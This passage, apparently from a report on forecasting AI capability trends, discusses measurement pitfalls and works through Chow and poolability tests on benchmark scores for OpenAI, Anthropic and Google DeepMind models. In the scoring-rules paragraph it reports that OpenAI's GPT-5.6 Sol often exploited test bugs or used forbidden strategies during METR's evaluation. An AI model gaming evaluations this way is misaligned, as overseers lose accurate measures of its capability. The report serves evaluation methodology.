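Release dates also include a delay that developers control. If OpenAI released models as soon as they were ready and Anthropic held each one back for three months, Anthropic's line would be about 3.6 points lower even if the two companies were equally capable. That is the whole gap between their lines in the worked example. A constant delay doesn't change a line's slope, but the slope will be too shallow if the delay grows over time.

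Internal models would be better evidence of what developers can do, but outsiders see few of them. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR says that it publishes results only once a model is public and that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models. After the May 2026 update, the list still had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

One model name can refer to several checkpoints, or saved versions of the model. METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview is for an early checkpoint. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested two checkpoints of Mythos Preview. The newer one was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks. A forecaster should keep public releases and internal checkpoints in separate histories because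 their dates mean different things.

### When test conditions create the difference

Even with a fixed list of models, scores measured under different conditions can mislead. Errors are harmful when they are larger for one developer or for recent models.

The scaffold, the software that runs a model as an agent by giving it tools and instructions and feeding back the results of its actions, is a common source of such errors. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models from three developers with three scaffolds on GAIA, a test for AI assistants. Changing the scaffold moved Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by as much as 28 percentage points on the harder of the two levels tested. At that level, the Claude models scored higher with a scaffold that had separate planning, acting and rating agents than with a simple loop, but the Gemini and GPT models did not. An evaluator who switched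 from the loop to that scaffold would make Anthropic look stronger without any change in the models.

Prompts seem to matter less, at least on simple tests. Epoch AI tried several prompts and sampling settings with OpenAI's gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference within chance variation for so few questions.

Some evidence also suggests that developers' own scaffolds give little advantage. METR (2026) compared its default scaffolds with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex by repeatedly resampling the results. Claude Code gave Claude Opus 4.5 a longer time horizon than the default in 50.7% of samples, and Codex did so for GPT-5 in 14.5%. On a different test, however, the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that GPT-5.4 models scored higher in Codex than in a plain terminal scaffold.

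METR used different default scaffolds for the two models, and preliminary results suggest that each model does better with its own default than with the other's. Using one scaffold for both could therefore put one model at a disadvantage, while choosing the best scaffold for each makes the result depend on how hard the evaluator searched. A forecaster can defend either policy if they apply it throughout the history.

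The choice of reasoning effort can distort the slope of a trend as well as comparisons between developers. McFadyen and colleagues gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models far larger token budgets. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised FrontierMath scores by 11.7 percentage points on average, though on only 12 problems. On SWE-Bench Pro, a coding test, going from 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points. The two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving earlier on FrontierMath, while later ones generally kept gaining. A small fixed budget would therefore understate the newest models' capabilities most and make the trend too shallow.

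McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched budgets over a wide range. The settings in Epoch AI's December 2025 table are hard to match. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 64,000 tokens for thinking and Claude Opus 4.5 had 32,000, while OpenAI's models ran at "high" or "xhigh" settings.

Scoring rules can matter even more. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often exploited bugs in the tests or used forbidden strategies. Its 50% time horizon was 11.3 hours if these attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if METR discarded them, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. The highest figure is more than four doublings above the lowest, which is about a year and a half of progress at OpenAI's recent rate. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had run on the same scaffold, so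 the choice of rule would affect some developers much more than others.

Developers' reports of their own scores look less worrying, at least on simple tests. Epoch AI compared published GPQA Diamond scores for eight models with its own runs and found no significant differences. For example, GPT-5 scored 85.7% in OpenAI's report and 84.5% in Epoch AI's test. But the standard errors were 2 to 3 points, too large to reveal slight inflation. Of the seven scores that developers reported themselves, six were higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference across the seven was 1.1 points, though this could easily be chance.

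A benchmark revision can change both the trend and the gap between developers. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and moved to new testing software. GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5's rose by 11%, from 289 to 320. Opus 4.5's horizon went from 2.1 times GPT-5's to 1.5 times. The horizons of two older versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR attributes most of the change to the tasks and random variation between runs, and a small part to the new software. METR (2026) separately describes a later correction to the analysis that cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less.

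Contamination means that a model has seen test problems or answers during training. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI found evidence of it in all the frontier models it tested, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI also audited 138 of the coding benchmark's 500 problems and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, such as tests that reject correct solutions. With about 82 flawed problems, even a very capable model shouldn't score much above 84%. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning drew on release notes for the software. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the best score had gained in six months. OpenAI did not measure which developer benefited most from contamination, so a forecaster can't correct for differences between developers.

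Training a model on a type of task may really make it better at those tasks without improving its other work. *How to game the METR plot* argues that developers were already training on cybersecurity and machine-learning tasks like those METR used, probably for commercial reasons. It adds that METR's suite had only 14 tasks in the relevant range of lengths at the time, so one or two extra successes could noticeably raise a model's horizon. This mechanism is plausible, but the paper doesn't show how much of any trend comes from targeted training. Comparing trends on tests that developers target with trends on tests they don't would be a better check.

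### An audit of the public record

In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones but found that the public data could not support the planned analysis. The resulting audit uses evidence up to 12 August 2026 and covers 62 AI systems, 12 benchmark versions, seven criteria for capability or impact, and 27 sources. Of the systems, 27 are closed and 35 are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. Costa recorded 144 dated events: 62 model releases, 62 benchmark results and 20 others, such as corrections, contamination findings and field experiments. A database with 408 links between these records lets readers trace which results depend on which sources and versions.

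The planned analysis required systems with both an estimate of training compute (the amount of calculation used in training) and a METR time horizon. Compute estimates exist for 43 systems and 50% horizons for 26, but only seven systems have both. None of the 35 open-weight systems has a horizon, though all have compute estimates. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 have no compute estimate, including all of those from 2026.

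Developers decide what to disclose, so these gaps are not random. A trend of capability against compute would rest on seven closed models, all from before 2026. The worked example avoids this problem by using public release dates, but these can't show how much of the progress came from compute.

Costa next checked whether scores carry over when a benchmark changes. Seven systems had results from both the original and the revised METR suite. Costa fitted a line to the logarithms of their horizons:

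log₂(new horizon) = α + β log₂(old horizon)

A β of 1 would mean that the revision multiplied every horizon by the same factor and left the slopes of trends unchanged. The estimate was 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390, so one doubling on the old suite corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. A forecaster who used old scores for one developer and new scores for another would create a difference of about 20% between the two developers' slopes.

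Costa also compared six systems on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope between the two sets of scores was 0.976 in logits, 1.312 in raw percentages and 1.984 in logarithms of the scores. A slope of 1 would mean that the tests differ by a simple shift, so whether they appear to do so depends on the scale. Even a slope of 1 would not prove that both tests measure the same ability, because MMLU-Pro changed the questions and the answer options.

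Six or seven systems are too few for a precise check. Costa calculates that a departure from 1 would have to be about 25% for these comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a 10% departure would take 23 to 31 systems, assuming the same noise and spread of scores. OpenAI's and Anthropic's slopes in the worked example differ by 10%, so a linking error of that size could produce the whole difference and still go undetected.

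The audit's measurements also come mostly from one source. Of the 71 events with substantive quantitative results, 52 (73.2%) come from METR's revised suite, and only six come from peer-reviewed publications. Sixteen sources contributed results, but the Herfindahl index (the sum of each source's squared share) is 0.542, which is equivalent to 1 / 0.542 = 1.85 equally large sources. The 52 METR results appear to be 50% and 80% horizons for the same 26 systems, so a flaw in METR's tasks could affect all of them.

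These percentages describe only Costa's sample, not all AI models. Costa selected systems partly for the analysis of compute and time horizons, so METR's large share is unsurprising. The concentration also matters less for the ECI, which combines dozens of benchmarks. The pattern of missing compute estimates is more serious because it reflects what developers disclose.

Costa reviewed 56 further sources and concluded that evaluators should plan for overlap, since no single better score would solve these problems. When evaluators revise a benchmark, they should test a panel of models on both versions. The panel should span the old range of scores and include several model families. Evaluators should also retest a fixed set of open-weight models over time, report performance across a range of budgets, and have different laboratories repeat measurements.

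For each dated forecast, Costa asks for:

1. the exact target and the population of systems it covers
2. the benchmark version, the history of its questions and the method of linking it to other versions
3. the exact model, scaffold, tools, scoring method and computing budget
4. the observations that support the trend, and how the forecaster treats missing data
5. the sources, how far they depend on each other and any independent replications
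6. a plan, fixed in advance, for testing the method on past data.

### What to record for each observation

Before running any test, a forecaster should write down for each score:

- the developer, the exact model version or checkpoint, and its public release date
- the rule that let the model in, with the scores of the models it excluded
- the benchmark version, the number of tasks run and the date of the score table
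- the prompt, scaffold, tools and API provider
- the reasoning setting, token budget and number of attempts
- who ran the test, and whether another score comes from the same source
- how the evaluator scored cheating and technical failures
- any evidence of contamination or targeted training
- the uncertainty range of the score.

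## Testing whether two developers share one trend: the Chow test

A line fitted to the scores of OpenAI's record-setting reasoning models rises by 14.05 points a year, and a line fitted to Anthropic's rises by 15.45. Even if both developers followed the same trend, two short histories would almost never give identical lines, because random errors shift and tilt each line. Before pooling the scores, a forecaster needs to know whether the lines differ by more than such errors would produce. The Chow test is the usual way to check this.

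Chow (1960), in *Tests of Equality Between Sets of Coefficients in Two Linear Regressions*, showed how to test whether additional observations belong to a regression that has already been fitted. The methods work for any number of additional observations and can also test only some of the coefficients. According to the Encyclopedia.com entry *Chow test*, students in the 1960s found the paper hard to understand. The test became widely used after Fisher (1970), in an expository note with the same title, explained all of Chow's tests as ordinary F-tests, which compare how well a simpler and a more flexible regression fit the same data.

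### The hypothesis and the statistic

Suppose each developer has its own trend line, with intercept a and slope b. The null hypothesis is that the developers share both:

a₁ = a₂ and b₁ = b₂

To test it, the forecaster fits one line to all the models and records its residual sum of squares, RSS_pooled. Then the forecaster fits a separate line to each developer's models, which gives RSS₁ and RSS₂, and computes

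F = [(RSS_pooled − RSS₁ − RSS₂) / k] / [(RSS₁ + RSS₂) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2k)]

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of models, and k is the number of coefficients in each fit, which is 2 for a straight line.

Separate lines always fit at least as well as a single line, so a smaller RSS alone is not evidence that the trends differ. If the developers share a trend, each extra coefficient still fits some of the random scatter and lowers the RSS by σ², the error variance, on average. Two straight lines have two more coefficients than one, so the expected improvement is 2σ², and dividing the observed improvement by k = 2 gives an estimate of σ². The denominator estimates σ² from the scatter around the separate lines, whether or not the developers share a trend. F should therefore be near 1 if they share a trend and larger if they don't.

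If the errors are independent, normally distributed and equally variable in both groups, F follows a known distribution even in small samples. The distribution's shape depends on two numbers called degrees of freedom, which are k for the numerator and n₁ + n₂ − 2k for the denominator. The forecaster rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level if F is above the critical value, which it would exceed 5% of the time if the null hypothesis were true. All three assumptions are open to doubt for AI models, and unequal variances can make the test reject too often or too rarely.

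### The nineteen scores

The scores below come from Epoch AI's table of 1 September 2026. Each model listed scored higher than every earlier reasoning model from the same developer. Epoch AI counts as reasoning models every model released after GPT-4.5 in February 2025, plus seven earlier ones, including o1-mini, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The column t gives the release date in years since 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini.

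| Developer | Model | Release date | t | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1-mini | 12 Sep 2024 | 0.000 | 136.64 |
| OpenAI | o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | 0.263 | 142.67 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 0.591 | 147.06 |
| OpenAI | o3-pro | 10 Jun 2025 | 0.742 | 147.51 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 0.901 | 150.00 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | 1.068 | 150.29 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 Dec 2025 | 1.246 | 155.07 |
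| OpenAI | GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 1.399 | 156.22 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 Mar 2026 | 1.476 | 158.55 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 Apr 2026 | 1.610 | 161.71 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 Feb 2025 | 0.452 | 141.80 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 0.690 | 143.02 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | 0.895 | 144.44 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | 1.046 | 146.93 |
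| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | 1.199 | 149.97 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | 1.399 | 154.98 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 Apr 2026 | 1.591 | 155.93 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 1.706 | 157.73 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | 1.739 | 162.48 |

The RSS is 13.09 around OpenAI's line and 26.08 around Anthropic's, for a total of 39.17. The tests below compare three ways of fitting the same nineteen scores.

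| Fit | Coefficients | Slope (points a year) | RSS | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate lines | 4 | 14.05 and 15.45 | 39.17 | 15 |
| Common slope, separate intercepts | 3 | 14.61 | 41.16 | 16 |
| One line for both | 2 | 13.64 | 97.49 | 17 |

The Chow test compares the top and bottom rows:

F = [(97.49 − 39.17) / 2] / [39.17 / 15] = 29.16 / 2.61 = 11.2

The critical value with 2 and 15 degrees of freedom is 3.68, so the test rejects a single line for both developers. If they shared one line and the assumptions about the errors held, an F this large would occur in about one in a thousand samples.

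### Which coefficient differs

An F of 11.2 is evidence that the lines differ, but it doesn't show whether they differ in level, in slope or in both. A single regression that contains both lines can separate the two:

y = a + bt + cD + d(D × t) + e

D is a dummy variable that equals 0 for OpenAI's models and 1 for Anthropic's. OpenAI's line is then a + bt, and Anthropic's is (a + c) + (b + d)t. The coefficient c is the difference between the intercepts, and d is the difference between the slopes.

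This regression gives the same two lines as fitting each developer separately, so its RSS is also 39.17. Testing whether c and d are both zero is the Chow test in another form. The practical advantage of the dummy form is that its coefficients indicate where the difference comes from. *Dummy Variables and Predictive Tests for Structural Change* (Dufour, 1980) credits the econometrician Damodar Gujarati with stressing this advantage.

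The estimate of d is 15.45 − 14.05 = 1.40 points a year. Its standard error is

SE(d) = s √(1/S₁ + 1/S₂) = 1.62 × √(1/2.56 + 1/1.67) = 1.61

where s is the square root of the error variance (2.61), and S₁ and S₂ are the sums of squared deviations of each developer's release dates from their average. The difference is therefore only 0.87 standard errors from zero, and it would have to be 2.13 standard errors away to be significant at the 5% level.

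The RSS values give the same answer. Forcing the slopes to be equal while leaving the intercepts free raises the RSS from 39.17 to 41.16:

F = (41.16 − 39.17) / 2.61 = 0.76

The critical value with 1 and 15 degrees of freedom is 4.54, so the test doesn't reject equal slopes. The two calculations are the same test, since 0.76 is the square of 0.87 and 4.54 is the square of 2.13.

When the slopes differ, the gap between the lines changes from day to day, and c is the gap only on the day the forecaster chose as t = 0. Choosing a different day changes c and its standard error, and can change whether c is significant, so c should not be read as the overall difference in level.

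| Day on which t = 0 | Anthropic's intercept minus OpenAI's | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2023 | −7.5 | 4.5 | −1.6 |
| 12 September 2024 | −5.1 | 1.9 | −2.7 |
| 1 October 2025 | −3.6 | 0.8 | −4.7 |
| 9 June 2026 | −2.7 | 1.3 | −2.1 |

The difference is clearly significant if the clock starts in October 2025 but not if it starts in January 2023, where both lines are far from their data. The last row falls just short of significance. The scores and the fitted lines are identical in all four cases. Ding's *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) explains that coefficients such as c depend on where the other variable has its zero, while the interaction coefficient, here d, does not. The choice of start date therefore doesn't affect the slope test.

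### Testing the intercepts

Testing the intercepts only after accepting a common slope avoids this problem, because the lines are then parallel and the gap between them is the same on every date. Pollock sets out the tests in this order in *The Analysis of Covariance*, and remarks that hardly anyone would want to assume equal intercepts without also assuming equal slopes.

The comparison is now between parallel lines and one line for both:

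F = (97.49 − 41.16) / (41.16 / 16) = 56.33 / 2.57 = 21.9

The critical value with 1 and 16 degrees of freedom is 4.49, so the test strongly rejects equal intercepts. With a common slope of 14.6 points a year, Anthropic's line runs 3.6 points below OpenAI's, with a 95% interval from 2.0 to 5.2. Dividing the gap by the slope gives a delay of about three months, with an interval from one and a half to a little over four months. This is a delay in public releases, so Anthropic's models were not necessarily less capable at any given time.

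Running two tests at the 5% level gives almost a 10% chance of at least one false rejection. Testing each at 2.5% raises the critical values to a little over 6, which changes neither result. Pollock notes that testing in steps can contradict the overall test, because the two procedures reject for slightly different sets of data. He considers such a conflict unlikely if the critical values are well chosen, and it does not arise here.

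### How the overall test could mislead

Fitting two separate lines instead of one lowers the RSS by 58.3. Allowing different intercepts accounts for 56.3 of this, or 97%, and allowing different slopes as well accounts for the other 2.0. The F of 11.2 is therefore almost entirely evidence that Anthropic's public models are behind OpenAI's, and it provides very little evidence about whether the two companies are improving at different rates.

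The forecaster shouldn't use one line for both developers, but the data give no reason to reject parallel lines. A forecaster who ran only the overall test would probably fit the developers separately and lose the common slope, which is the part of pooling that helps most with a forecast.

The overall test can also fail in the opposite direction, by not rejecting a single line when the slope test rejects equal slopes. Suppose, with the same number of models and the same scatter, that the slope test gave an F of 5.0, above its critical value of 4.54, and that forcing the intercepts to be equal as well did not worsen the fit further. The overall test divides the same loss of fit by two coefficients instead of one, so its F would be 2.5, well below its critical value of 3.68.

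For trend forecasts, the slope test should be the main test and the overall test at most a preliminary one, because only an error in the slope causes a forecast error that grows with time.

### A developer with only one or two models

The standard formula needs a residual scatter for both groups, and a straight line passes exactly through any two points. For a group too small to fit, Chow proposed a predictive test. The forecaster fits a line to the larger group alone and checks whether the other group's scores fall where that line predicts. Dufour gives the statistic as

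F = [(RSS_all − RSS₁) / n₂] / [RSS₁ / (n₁ − k)]

where RSS₁ comes from the larger group's own line and RSS_all from one line through both groups. The degrees of freedom are n₂ and n₁ − k.

Thinking Machines, a newer AI company, has two models in Epoch AI's table, both released on 15 July 2026. The better one, Inkling-Small, scored 150.2, while OpenAI's line predicts 163.3 for that date. The predictive F is 74, far above the critical value of 5.32, so Inkling-Small doesn't fit OpenAI's trend. But we can't tell from one score whether Thinking Machines is behind by a constant amount or improving more slowly. A forecaster would have to assume a slope, and using OpenAI's would be a guess.

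The same test can check a single model against its own developer's earlier ones. A line through Anthropic's first eight models rises by 13.98 points a year and predicts 158.0 for Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5. The RSS rises from 11.61 to 26.08 when Fable 5 joins the fit:

F = (26.08 − 11.61) / (11.61 / 6) = 7.5

This is above the critical value of 5.99. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because Fable 5 was singled out for its unusually high score, and a test chosen after seeing the data rejects the null hypothesis too easily. Without Fable 5, the latest Anthropic model in the data, Anthropic's slope is almost identical to OpenAI's 14.05, so almost all of the estimated difference of 1.4 points a year comes from that one model. Removing it barely changes the gap in level between the parallel lines, which goes from 3.6 to 3.9 points.

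Dufour showed that the predictive test is equivalent to adding a separate dummy variable for every observation in the second group. Each dummy's coefficient is the distance between that observation and the first group's line, and its t-statistic indicates whether the distance is unusual. Dufour applied the method to an equation that related growth in US national output to the money stock and government spending. Both Chow tests found a change between 1953–1969 and 1970–1976. But only two of the 28 quarters in the later period had clearly significant prediction errors, and without those two, neither test was significant.

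Anthropic's models deviate from OpenAI's line much more consistently. Eight of the nine score 2.1 to 5.7 points below it, and only Fable 5 scores above it, by 0.5 points. A few odd scores therefore can't explain the rejection of a single line for both developers. The predictive test for all nine models gives F = 5.7, above the critical value of 3.39.

Dufour recommends running both the standard and predictive versions of the test when each group has enough data to fit its own line. The standard version tests for a difference in the coefficients. The predictive version is sensitive to any departure from the first group's line, including a temporary one, and helps show when it occurred.

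### More than two developers

Economists often face the same question with many groups, such as countries or households observed over several years. Baltagi (2021), in *Test of Hypotheses with Panel Data*, describes it as a choice between a restricted model, with the same parameters for everyone, and an unrestricted one whose parameters vary between groups. The usual poolability test extends Chow's to any number of regressions. For G groups with n observations in total, and a straight line for each group, the version for all coefficients is

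F = [(RSS_pooled − RSS_separate) / 2(G − 1)] / [RSS_separate / (n − 2G)]

To test only whether the slopes are equal, SAS's *PANEL Procedure* replaces the single line with lines that share a slope but have separate intercepts. This reduces the number of restrictions from 2(G − 1) to G − 1.

Google DeepMind can serve as a third group. Six of its reasoning models in Epoch AI's table each scored higher than all its earlier ones: Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, the March and June 2025 versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The slope of their trend is 12.4 points a year. With all 25 models, the tests give the following results.

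| Hypothesis for the three developers | F | 5% critical value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line for all | 4.8 | 2.90 | Rejected |
| Equal slopes | 1.0 | 3.52 | Not rejected |
| Equal intercepts, given equal slopes | 8.5 | 3.47 | Rejected |

The pattern is the same as with two developers, but the third, Google DeepMind, adds less information than you would expect from six models. Its scores scatter far more widely around their line, which raises the average error variance from 2.61 to 3.92. The larger variance also makes it harder to detect a difference between OpenAI and Anthropic, even though their scores haven't changed.

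Poolability tests can reject equal slopes when there is enough data. *Hsiao test*, a documentation page for an R package, applies one such procedure to a well-known dataset on petrol demand in 18 countries. The procedure tests all coefficients together, then the slopes, and then the intercepts if the slopes appear equal. The overall F is 129 and the slope F is 27, both with p-values below 0.001. With 342 observations, the slope test has 270 denominator degrees of freedom, compared with 15 for OpenAI and Anthropic.

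Pesaran and Yamagata (2005) explain in *Testing Slope Homogeneity in Large Panels* that the standard F-test suits data with few groups and long histories, and that it can perform poorly when error variances differ between groups. For many groups, they propose a test based on how widely the individual slopes spread around a pooled slope, with more weight given to the precisely estimated slopes. In their simulations, this test worked with as few as ten observations per group and as many as 200 groups.

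Even tests designed for many groups can overlook a few exceptions. Raiola and Salish (2025), in *Detection Boundaries for Panel Slope Homogeneity Tests Under Small-Group Heterogeneity*, studied three such tests when most groups share a slope and a minority does not. In large samples, the smallest difference that the tests can detect is proportional to

N^(1/4) / √(MT)

where N is the number of groups, M is the number of exceptions and T is the number of observations per group. With M and T fixed, having sixteen times as many groups doubles the difference needed. A forecaster who pooled dozens of developers could therefore get a reassuring result even though a handful of them, possibly the leading ones, were on a different trend. Testing the developers of interest directly avoids this dilution, provided that the forecaster names them before looking at their slopes.

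### How large a difference the test could miss

The slope test did not reject equal slopes for OpenAI and Anthropic, but this is weak evidence that they are equal. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −2.0 to 4.8 points a year, so the data are compatible with Anthropic improving somewhat more slowly than OpenAI or about a third faster.

A power calculation makes the weakness explicit. Power is the probability that a test rejects the null hypothesis when a difference of a given size really exists. Shieh (2017), in *On tests of treatment-covariate interactions*, gives the calculation for two regression slopes. If the true difference is Δ, the test statistic follows a noncentral t distribution, a version of the t distribution for cases where the true difference isn't zero. Its noncentrality parameter is the true difference in units of its standard error:

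λ = Δ / [σ √(1/S₁ + 1/S₂)] = Δ / 1.61

The power is the probability that a statistic from this distribution, with 15 degrees of freedom, falls above 2.13 or below −2.13. The power shown below is based on the release dates in the table and an error standard deviation of 1.62 points.

| True difference in slopes (points a year) | Chance of rejecting equal slopes |
|---|---|
| 1.4 | 13% |
| 2 | 21% |
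| 3 | 42% |
| 4 | 64% |
| 4.8 | 80% |
| 6 | 94% |

If the true difference were the 1.4 points a year estimated from the data, the test would fail to detect it about seven times in eight. The difference would have to be about 4.8 points a year, a third of the common slope, for the test to have the conventional 80% chance of detecting it. With a difference that large, two developers that started level would be almost four months of progress apart after one year.

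The 4.8-point difference needed for 80% power is itself uncertain, because the error variance is estimated from only nineteen models. A 95% interval for the error standard deviation runs from 1.2 to 2.5 points, so the difference needed could be from about 3.6 to 7.5 points a year.

Ding warns that tests of interactions usually lack power because the smallest group limits their precision. Here the limiting group is Anthropic's models. Even if OpenAI's slope were known exactly, the standard error of the difference between the slopes would fall only from 1.61 to 1.25. Doubling the number of models from each developer over the same period would help more, but the slopes would still have to differ by about 3.3 points a year for the test to have 80% power.

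Longer histories help most. To detect a difference of 1.4 points a year with 80% power, both histories would have to be about 2.2 times as long, with the same pace of release and the same scatter. That means waiting until roughly early 2028 and assuming that neither trend changes before then. Future release dates are also unknown, and Shieh recommends averaging the power over their possible values when planning how much data to collect.

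A forecaster who wants positive evidence for a common slope should use an equivalence test. The forecaster chooses in advance the largest difference that wouldn't matter, say 2 points a year, then checks whether the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely between −2 and 2. For OpenAI and Anthropic, that interval runs from −1.4 to 4.2. It includes 0 and extends past 2, so the data don't establish whether the slopes are different or nearly the same.

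A common slope can give better estimates even if the two developers' true slopes differ. Under the assumptions of the test, it has a lower mean squared error for both developers if the true difference is smaller than the standard error of the estimated difference, which is 1.61 points a year. If the difference is larger, the bias from pooling outweighs the gain in precision. But at a true difference of 1.61, a test at the 5% level would reject equal slopes only about 15% of the time, so it often allows pooling when separate slopes would be more accurate.

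The estimated difference of 1.4 is slightly below this break-even point, which mildly favours a common slope, but the true difference could easily be above it.

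## Unequal error variance and dependent observations

The F-tests on OpenAI's and Anthropic's scores assume equal error variance and independent errors. The first assumption looks doubtful because the estimated error variance is 3.73 for Anthropic (26.08 / 7) and 1.64 for OpenAI (13.09 / 8).

### How unequal variances distort the Chow test

The denominator of the Chow test is a weighted average of the two variances:

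(8 × 1.64 + 7 × 3.73) / 15 = 2.61

The weights are the residual degrees of freedom, so the larger group gets more weight. But most of the uncertainty about the difference between two lines comes from the smaller group, whose line is estimated less precisely. If the smaller group is also noisier, the denominator is too small and the test rejects too often, whereas it rejects too rarely if the smaller group is less noisy.

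*Use of the Chow Test under Heteroscedasticity* (Toyoda, 1974) approximated the size of this error, and *Some Further Evidence on the Use of the Chow Test under Heteroskedasticity* (Schmidt and Sickles, 1977) calculated it exactly. *Testing for Structural Change under Heteroscedasticity* (Tansel, 1987) summarizes their results. When the groups are the same size but their variances are very different, a nominal 5% test rejects a true null hypothesis somewhat more than 5% of the time. When the group sizes differ, the true rate can be far above or below 5%.

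*Bounds on the Effect of Heteroscedasticity on the Chow Test* (Giles and Lieberman, 1991) gives the highest rejection rates that any explanatory variables could produce with Schmidt and Sickles' group sizes. The last column of the table below lists these limits. The two columns before it list the rates for straight lines with normal errors and similarly spread release dates.

| Group sizes | Noisier group | True rate, variance ratio 2 | True rate, variance ratio 10 | Highest possible rate, variance ratio 10 |
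|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | Either | 5.2% | 6.6% | 26.0% |
| 30 and 20 | The 30 | 3.4% | 1.9% | 16.0% |
| 30 and 20 | The 20 | 7.4% | 12.6% | 28.7% |
| 40 and 10 | The 40 | 1.2% | 0.04% | 8.9% |
| 40 and 10 | The 10 | 13.7% | 38.8% | 51.3% |

Toyoda concluded that the test behaves well if at least one group is very large. That is too optimistic when the other group is small and noisy. As the large group grows, the denominator settles at that group's variance, while the numerator still reflects the small group's. For two straight lines, the true rejection rate of a 5% test then approaches

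0.05^(1/θ)

where θ is the small group's variance divided by the large group's. The rate is 22% if θ is 2 and 74% if θ is 10. A forecaster who compares a new developer's few models with a long industry history is in roughly this position.

OpenAI and Anthropic are a much easier case because they have ten and nine models. If the true variance ratio were 2.28, as estimated, the 5% test would wrongly reject a single line about 6% of the time. Giles and Lieberman's method gives a worst-case critical value of 6.1 for these group sizes at that ratio, compared with the usual 3.68. The F statistic for a single line is 11.2, well above both, and the variance ratio would have to be nearly 10 to put the rejection in doubt.

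### Checking whether the variances differ

The simplest check divides the larger estimated variance by the smaller:

F = 3.73 / 1.64 = 2.28

With 7 and 8 degrees of freedom, the one-sided 5% critical value is 3.50, so the test does not reject equal variances. (A forecaster who decides which variance goes on top only after seeing the data should use the two-sided value, 4.53.)

This result is weak evidence that the variances are equal. If the true ratio were 2.28, the one-sided test would detect it only 28% of the time. The true ratio would have to be about 6.8 for the test to detect it 80% of the time. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.5 to 11. The estimate also depends heavily on one model, Claude Fable 5. Without it, Anthropic's error variance falls to 1.94 and the ratio falls to 1.18.

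Other checks look for different patterns:

- The Goldfeld–Quandt test sorts the observations by date, or by another variable that might affect the scatter. It fits separate lines to the first and last parts, often leaving out the middle, and compares the two error variances. In a wheat-supply example in SHAZAM's *Heteroskedasticity*, a guide to a statistics package, the ratio between two periods is 11.1 with 10 and 10 degrees of freedom, which is overwhelming evidence of a change. Splitting nine or ten models in this way would leave two or three degrees of freedom in each part.
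- The Breusch–Pagan test regresses the squared residuals on whatever might explain the scatter. With the developer as the only explanation, the statistic here is 1.4, below the critical value of 3.84.
- Levene's test compares the average absolute residuals, which makes it less sensitive to extreme errors. The averages are 0.93 points for OpenAI and 1.46 for Anthropic. The resulting F of 2.0 is below the critical value of 4.45.

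Dufour, Khalaf and colleagues (1998) caution that the common tests of equal variance generally rely on large-sample approximations, which may give the wrong rejection rate in small samples. More importantly, a forecaster shouldn't use any of these tests to choose a method. Long and Ervin (1999) advise against such screening in *Using Heteroscedasticity Consistent Standard Errors in the Linear Regression Model*. A test that misses a ratio of 2.28 nearly three times out of four can't justify assuming equal variances. It is safer to allow the variances to differ from the start.

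### Comparing the lines without a common variance

A Wald test divides an estimated difference by a standard error that doesn't assume equal variances. For the slopes, with S₁ and S₂ again the sums of squared deviations of the release dates, this gives

(b₂ − b₁) / √(s₁²/S₁ + s₂²/S₂) = 1.40 / √(1.64/2.56 + 3.73/1.67) = 1.40 / 1.69 = 0.83

The standard error was 1.61 with a common variance, so the change is small. To test intercepts and slopes together, the Wald statistic is

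W = (β̂₁ − β̂₂)′ [s₁²(X₁′X₁)⁻¹ + s₂²(X₂′X₂)⁻¹]⁻¹ (β̂₁ − β̂₂)

where β̂ is a developer's estimated intercept and slope, and X has a column of ones and a column of release dates. For the nineteen models, W is 20.9, far above the large-sample critical value of 5.99. Anthropic's line still differs from OpenAI's in level, and the slopes still show no clear difference.

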